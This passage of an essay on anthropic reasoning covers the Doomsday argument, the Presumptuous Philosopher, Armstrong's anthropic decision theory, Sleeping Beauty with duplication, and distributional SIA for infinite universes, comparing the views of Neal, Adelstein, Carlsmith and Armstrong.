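Neal gives a numerical example of the Doomsday argument. Suppose you are about the 60 billionth human, and you initially think that 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ are equally likely as the total number of humans who will ever live. Under SSA with all humans in the reference class, your birth rank is 1,000 times more probable if the total is 10¹¹, so the probability of the larger total falls from 1/2 to about 1/1,000.

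Under SIA, the larger future first gains a factor of 1,000, because it contains 1,000 times as many people you could have been. The two factors cancel. FNC and SSA with the narrowest reference class reach the same answer more directly, because both futures contain a 60 billionth human, who is equally likely to have your memories in each.

Armstrong compares the argument to rowing across a lake that might be 200 meters, 10 kilometers or 100 kilometers wide. After 50 meters you haven't reached the other side, but that would be true whatever the width, so you have learned nothing about it. This won't persuade someone who accepts SSA, who would say that being born is more like parachuting onto a random spot on the lake. If you landed 50 meters from the shore, you would have some reason to think that the lake was small.

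Neal's examples are harder to dismiss. If archaeologists found that another 100 billion people had lived in ancient China, the smaller total would rise to 2 × 10¹¹ and our odds of a large future would double, from 1:1,000 to 1:500. He also imagines a villager in the Himalayas who knows that her village of 100 people is the highest in the world. By the same logic, she should conclude that the world's population is probably a few million rather than a few billion.

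In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, Matthew Adelstein argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept even stranger predictions. Suppose a device will destroy the world only if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47. With Neal's two population totals, someone who rejects SIA would have to raise the probability of a 47 from 2% to about 95% before the number is drawn.

This is a strong objection to SSA with a wide class. Adelstein thinks that narrowing the class doesn't avoid the objection, because it leaves out the evidence of having been born early. But in a medium-sized universe, SSA with the narrowest class includes that evidence, because your date of birth is among the experiences that someone must have to count as you and so is already part of q. The device then has its usual 2% chance of producing a 47.

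Normal updating can still lead to the Doomsday argument, depending on the prior. Armstrong points out that if you divide the prior probability of each possible world by the number of observers in it and then update normally, you get the same answers as SSA. He thinks this prior is strange, but normal updating doesn't rule it out.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher is sure that the universe with a trillion times as many observers is the real one, and sees no need for an experiment. Whether SIA supports this depends on what the philosopher knows. Suppose everyone knows their birth rank among all observers, and the philosopher is number 24,601. Both universes have exactly one observer with that number, so SIA favors neither. SSA with a wide reference class is just as presumptuous as the philosopher, because it favors the smaller universe by a trillion to one.

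If the philosopher doesn't know their birth rank, and the larger universe is like a trillion independent copies of the smaller one, SIA does favor the larger universe by a trillion to one. Bostrom intended this case, since he introduced the example for people who don't know their birth rank. He noted that we may not know ours either if there is intelligent life elsewhere.

The theories' agreement doesn't help here. As long as duplicates are unlikely, FNC and SSA with the narrowest class also support the philosopher's conclusion, because the larger universe has a trillion times as many chances to produce someone with exactly those memories.

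Neal thinks the conclusion is reasonable when the theories differ in how densely observers are spread through a universe of fixed size. He discusses a theory that planets like Earth can form only in a small part of the galaxy, say a tenth. SIA makes this theory ten times less likely relative to one that allows them everywhere. If we then discover that the Sun is in the special region, the theory becomes ten times more likely, and the two updates cancel. Neal compares this to finding a fish in an acidic lake, which isn't evidence about whether the species also lives in other lakes. Under SSA with all intelligent observers in the reference class, we would end up favoring the restrictive theory by 10:1.

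Neal is less sure about theories that differ in the size of the universe. The physicist Ken Olum suggested giving larger universes a lower prior in proportion to their size, which would cancel the effect. Neal finds this contrived, but he doesn't think equal priors are any better justified, because nothing in our experience or evolution has prepared us to judge the shape of the universe. He concludes that the example is too unclear to count against SIA or FNC.

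The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks we should seriously consider accepting the presumptuous conclusion. He compares it to the repugnant conclusion in population ethics, the claim that a large enough number of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of very good ones. Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion because the theories that avoid it have worse problems, and Carlsmith thinks this may also be true of theories that avoid the presumptuous conclusion.

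One of his examples puts Earth at the center of a sphere full of observers, who all know they aren't at the center. Scientists don't know the sphere's size. Under SIA, the number of distant observers doesn't matter, because none of them could be us. Under SSA with everyone in the reference class, we should be confident the sphere is small, whatever the scientists think. Carlsmith also argues that the philosopher's reasoning is the same as a thirder's in the Sleeping Beauty problem, only with larger numbers.

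This is a good argument against treating the Presumptuous Philosopher as a decisive objection to SIA, though it makes odds of a trillion to one no more believable. Carlsmith doesn't think anyone should be that confident in practice, because nobody should be certain of SIA. If the philosopher bet on the larger universe and the experiment supported the smaller one, that would be a reason to doubt SIA.

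## What changes when there are exact copies

The theories agree in a medium-sized universe because it probably doesn't contain a second person with exactly your experiences. They disagree about the coin toss that creates one person on heads and two identical people on tails. SIA again gives tails a probability of 2/3, while FNC and SSA with the narrowest reference class give it 1/2.

In his 2011 paper on anthropic decision theory (ADT), revised in 2017, Armstrong switched from asking how likely tails is to asking what the copies should do.

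### Deciding without anthropic probabilities

Suppose someone offers everyone in the coin example a coupon that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most each person should pay for it?

The answer doesn't follow from the probability of tails alone. The copies are identical, so they will make the same choice, and Armstrong points out that decision theorists disagree about whether you may use this fact. In causal decision theory, you count only what your own act brings about, so you ignore the other copy's purchase. In evidential decision theory, you count whatever your act is evidence for, so on tails you count two purchases. If you want the copies to gain as much as possible between them, these are the highest prices worth paying:

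| | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 2/3 | 4/5 |

Someone who pays up to 2/3 could be a halfer or a thirder. The figure of 4/5 comes from counting the second copy twice, once in the probability of tails and again in the payoff.

ADT avoids the choice between SSA and SIA. It uses only the ordinary 50% chance of each result, the fact that identical copies choose alike, and what the copies want. One of the consistency principles Armstrong uses to support it is that you can commit yourself to a future decision, unless your future self will have forgotten the commitment or will want something different. The day before the experiment, Sleeping Beauty knows who she is and faces an ordinary fair coin. She can work out which policy she wants her later selves to follow, and they can then follow it.

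The people in the coin example have no earlier self to commit them, so Armstrong relies on the principle that a problem's history doesn't matter if the agents, choices, consequences and chances are the same. For example, Beauty could take a drug that erased her memories from before the experiment but didn't change her preferences. She would then be in much the same position as someone newly created, and she would have no reason to choose differently than she would without the drug.

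Now let the price be x. On heads, one copy loses x. On tails, two copies gain 1 − x each. If the copies care about their total gain, the expected value of buying is

½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

so they buy at any price below 2/3, as if SIA were true. If they care about their average gain, it is

½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x

and they buy only below 1/2, as if SSA were true.

Under ADT, choosing a reference class becomes choosing whom to care about. Suppose 1,000 bystanders exist however the coin lands, and the copies want to raise the average gain of everyone, including the bystanders. They should then pay up to about 0.6664, which is also the probability SSA gives to tails when the reference class includes the bystanders.

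Selfish copies are harder. Armstrong first thought that they would act like copies who care about the average, but in 2014 other LessWrong users argued that they would buy at any price below 2/3. Call the two people who exist on tails Jack and Roger, and suppose each is equally likely to be the only one on heads. If Jack is indifferent to worlds without him, he has a 1/4 chance of losing x on heads and a 1/2 chance of gaining 1 − x on tails, so he buys below 2/3. But if Jack and Roger are identical, Jack may see no difference between a heads world containing him and one containing his perfect copy. His chance of losing x is then 1/2, so he buys only below 1/2.

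Armstrong concluded that neither version of selfishness is the true one. We learned what "selfish" means from lives with a single future, in which the two versions always agree.

ADT also covers agents who aren't identical, through what Armstrong calls self-confirming linkings. If two agents each believe that the other will buy exactly when they do, and both act on the belief, the belief is true. They can create such a linking by openly promising to act on such beliefs. Armstrong claims only that agents who do this can make gains that others miss, not that it is the ideal way to decide. He describes ADT as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory, in which you follow the policy you would have chosen before learning anything about your own situation.

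### Three questions about one coin

Armstrong later came to think that questions about the probabilities had answers too. In *Anthropic probabilities*, he imagines creating a small or a large universe over and over to count how often each thing happens. Suppose the coin example runs 800 times and produces 400 universes with one person and 400 with two.

Of the 1,200 people who ever live, 800 are in a two-person universe, which gives SIA's answer of 2/3. Of the 800 universes, 400 have two people, which gives SSA's answer of 1/2. Both are correct answers to different questions. If every universe had exactly one person, the two proportions would be the same, so in everyday life we never have to say which one we mean by "the probability".

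FNC answers a third question, which is what share of the universes containing someone with exactly your experiences have two people. At the moment of waking, that share is 1/2. Then each person sees one random bit, and yours is a 1. There are 200 one-person universes and 300 two-person universes in which someone sees a 1, so the share rises to 0.6.

The bits have nothing to do with the coin. If your first bit had been a 0, your probability of tails would also have risen to 0.6, so you knew before looking that it would rise. This violates conservation of expected evidence, the rule that your probability now should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have after looking.

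The drift happens because FNC counts a two-person universe only once when both people have the same experiences, and each new bit makes such matches rarer. The drift hardly affects practical questions, since real people's experiences diverged long ago. It is still a serious fault in a rule for what to believe, because a rational person shouldn't have to wait for irrelevant evidence before changing their beliefs in a way they can already foresee.

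Armstrong thinks ADT works well because what you want determines which question you need to answer. Copies who care about the total need to know where most copies are, while copies who care about the average need to know which kind of universe they are in.

### How Armstrong's view changed

Armstrong presented ADT on LessWrong in six daily posts from 1 to 6 November 2011, according to LessWrong's *Anthropics* index. He then held for about seven years that there were no anthropic probabilities to find.

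On 14 June 2018, Armstrong argued in *Anthropics made easy?* that surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. Five days later, he wrote in *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* that anthropic probability is "not a coherent concept". The two posts are compatible because the paradoxes involve copies and the Cold War doesn't. That December, he explained in *Anthropic probabilities and cost functions* why copies cause a problem for probability. If you give an event a 10% probability, you expect to see events like it about a tenth of the time, but once you have copies, it is unclear whether "you" means this copy, all of them or some weighted average.

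Armstrong announced his change of mind in *Anthropic probabilities* on 14 January 2019, and "Anthropics is pretty normal" followed three days later. By June 2021, he was describing SIA as ordinary updating on your own existence when there are no exact duplicates, and in July he recommended it as the default for everyday problems. His reasons for the choice were personal. He finds SIA's questions more natural than SSA's and prefers total to average utilitarianism, so a halfer with different values has no reason to share his preference for SIA.

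### Copying someone who already exists

In his 2026 defense of normal updating, Armstrong promised two further results, one about copies and one about infinite universes. The first appears in *Anthropic reasoning with duplication is not consistent*. In its version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, she wakes on Monday in room 1. On tails, a machine duplicates her overnight, and one copy wakes in each of two identical rooms. On Tuesday, everyone learns their room number. Nobody loses any memories, unlike in Elga's version.

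Armstrong wants Beauty's probabilities to satisfy conservation of expected evidence and a condition he calls "simple Bayes". Whenever she can tell which person she is in each possible world, simple Bayes requires her to rule out the worlds where nobody has her exact history and leave the relative odds of the rest unchanged.

On Sunday, simple Bayes gives heads 1/2. On Tuesday, a Beauty in room 2 knows that the coin landed tails. A Beauty in room 1 should give heads 1/2, because exactly one person has her history whichever way the coin landed. On Monday, she expects to end up at either 1/2 or 0, so her probability of heads should be between them, and therefore below 1/2. But she knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking shouldn't have moved her from 1/2, and no probability for Monday meets both conditions.

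*Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result* identifies where each rule fails. The table gives the probability of heads.

| Rule | Sunday | Monday | Tuesday, in room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| SSA, counting only current copies of Beauty | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA applied to complete future histories | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

SIA is inconsistent between Sunday and Monday, when the duplication happens. SSA is consistent from day to day but violates simple Bayesian updating on Tuesday. The last rule is also consistent, but on Sunday it assigns a 1/3 chance of heads to a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. FNC would become this rule, and stop drifting, if people applied it to their complete future histories.

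Armstrong still considers SIA the best of these, because it fails only when someone duplicates an existing person, not when people are born, die or are newly created. The failure is still strange, because if Beauty arranges on Sunday to have a billion copies of herself made on tails, she knows she will wake up almost certain of tails, even if the coin has already landed and her choice can't affect it.

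Several commenters rejected simple Bayes because it uses only the fact that *someone* with Beauty's history is in room 1. They argued that she learns on Tuesday that *she* is there, so she should move to 2/3, as a halfer does in the original coin example. One of them added that the dispute between halfers and thirders has always been about whether finding out who you are gives you information. Armstrong replied that he wasn't trying to refute either theory, only to show that each must lack some property that ordinary probability has. The proof does show that, but a halfer will not much mind giving up simple Bayes.

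A thirder defended the overnight change with a pair of bets. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that loses $6 on heads and wins $7 on tails. On Monday, a bookmaker who has also been through the duplicating machine offers each copy a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $4 on tails. Someone whose credence in heads stays at 1/2 will accept every bet. If the copies share one bank account, it ends up $1 down whether the coin lands heads or tails, since on tails the Monday bet happens twice. A thirder turns down the Monday bet and avoids the certain loss.

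Armstrong accepted the example but thought it supported ADT. The loss on tails is certain only if you add up what the two copies lose, and copies who care about the average would count it differently. In a comment on the simplified proof, he returned to what he called "my old conclusion", that decision theory is more fundamental than probability theory.

### Whether decisions can replace beliefs

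In his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority* (2022), Carlsmith treats anthropic reasoning as a question about belief, namely how to divide your confidence among possible worlds and the people you might be in them. He argues that SIA is the better answer. In his earlier posts on SIA, he accepted that people who worry about inconsistency over time can adopt an updateless decision theory, but he warned against giving up on the question of what to believe. A selfish person, or someone who follows causal decision theory, can still wonder whether humanity will end soon or whether the universe is infinite. We don't answer that person's question by assuming ethical views they reject and then saying the question no longer matters.

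Armstrong's 2026 posts contain a partial reply. You can treat stating a probability as a decision and score it by the squared distance between your number and the truth. If you say h for heads, the penalty is (1 − h)² on heads and h² for each copy on tails. Adding the copies' penalties makes h = 1/3 the best choice, while averaging them makes it 1/2. Someone who cares only about being right can therefore get a definite probability from ADT, but must first choose between adding and averaging. Wanting to be right about the coin doesn't determine that choice, so this form of Carlsmith's objection remains.

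### Infinite universes

If the universe is infinite, you probably have exact copies too far away to meet. Some people conclude that our existence then tells us nothing about how likely life is, because life would arise somewhere however unlikely it was. Armstrong replied in 2021 that, by the same argument, we couldn't learn about gravity. In an infinite universe without gravity, some people would see objects fall by chance, yet nobody thinks this makes our observations of gravity worthless.

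Armstrong used proportions to define probabilities in an infinite universe. He considered the observers within a sphere who have seen Y, and the share of them who have also seen X. If this share approaches a single value as the sphere grows, and the value is the same wherever the sphere is centered, he defined it as the probability of X given Y. He concluded that infinite universes cause no more trouble for anthropic probabilities than for ordinary ones.

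In 2026, he seemed to say the opposite. *Anthropic reasoning has issues with infinite worlds* argues that we can't learn anything using SIA in a universe like ours, if ours is infinite. Every possible observation would occur infinitely often, so under every hypothesis infinitely many people would have your evidence, and SIA would give you no way to favor one hypothesis over another. SIA can also fail when every possible world is finite. Suppose world number n has a prior of 1/2ⁿ and contains 2ⁿ copies of you. SIA multiplies the two, which gives every world a weight of 1, and because there are infinitely many worlds, the total weight is infinite.

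The 2021 argument used proportions and the 2026 criticism is about counting, so the two claims conflict less than they seem to. But the earlier conclusion was too optimistic. You can use a proportion to work out what to expect within one infinite universe, but SIA also requires a weight for each universe, and that weight depends on the count.

Armstrong's replacement is distributional SIA, or D-SIA. For each world, you sort the people you might be into types and give the types probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1. You then multiply the world's prior by

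1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The sum in the denominator is the probability you should expect to have given to your actual type just before learning which type you are. If there are N equally likely types, the sum is 1/N and the world's prior goes up by a factor of N, exactly as under SIA. The factor is finite even if there are infinitely many types.

For example, suppose there are infinitely many galaxies with two rooms in each. Someone flips a coin and creates a person in room 1 of every galaxy if it lands heads, or in every room if it lands tails. There are infinitely many people either way, so counting them doesn't help. Under D-SIA, the types can be the room numbers. Heads has one type and a factor of 1, while tails has two equally likely types and a factor of 2, so the probability of heads is 1/3, as it would be with a single galaxy.

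D-SIA requires you to choose the types and their probabilities. Here the choice seems natural because we can compare the rooms within each galaxy, but it is less clear in other problems. You must also choose when to apply the factor. Suppose a world has three types with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and you are about to learn whether you belong to the first. If you apply the factor beforehand, the world's prior ends up multiplied by 4/3 whatever you learn. If you wait, it is multiplied by 1 if you are the first type and by 2 if you aren't. Armstrong proves that waiting makes no difference on average, but it can change your answer in a particular case. D-SIA can also fail to give a finite total across worlds, unless every world has at least one type whose probability is above some fixed minimum.

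People sometimes argue that SIA proves the universe is infinite, because a world with infinitely many copies of you would outweigh any finite one. Armstrong regards this as a reason to reject the counting version of SIA, since the argument relies on the rule in exactly the cases where it fails. D-SIA doesn't settle whether the universe is infinite, because the answer depends on whether you treat endless repetitions of the same person as one type or many, and you couldn't find out which is right by observation.

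This gives some force to the complaint that Armstrong's 2019 post calls anthropics normal only after setting aside copies, which are what halfers and thirders argue about. For the Cold War or asteroid impacts, Armstrong has a good reply: these problems don't involve copies, and people were getting them wrong by importing puzzles from cases that do. The reply is weaker if the universe is infinite, because then even someone asking about the Cold War has copies. In 2026, Armstrong still treats such problems as local. D-SIA supports this if you choose types that ignore distant repetitions, but someone who insists on counting every copy has no reason to choose them.
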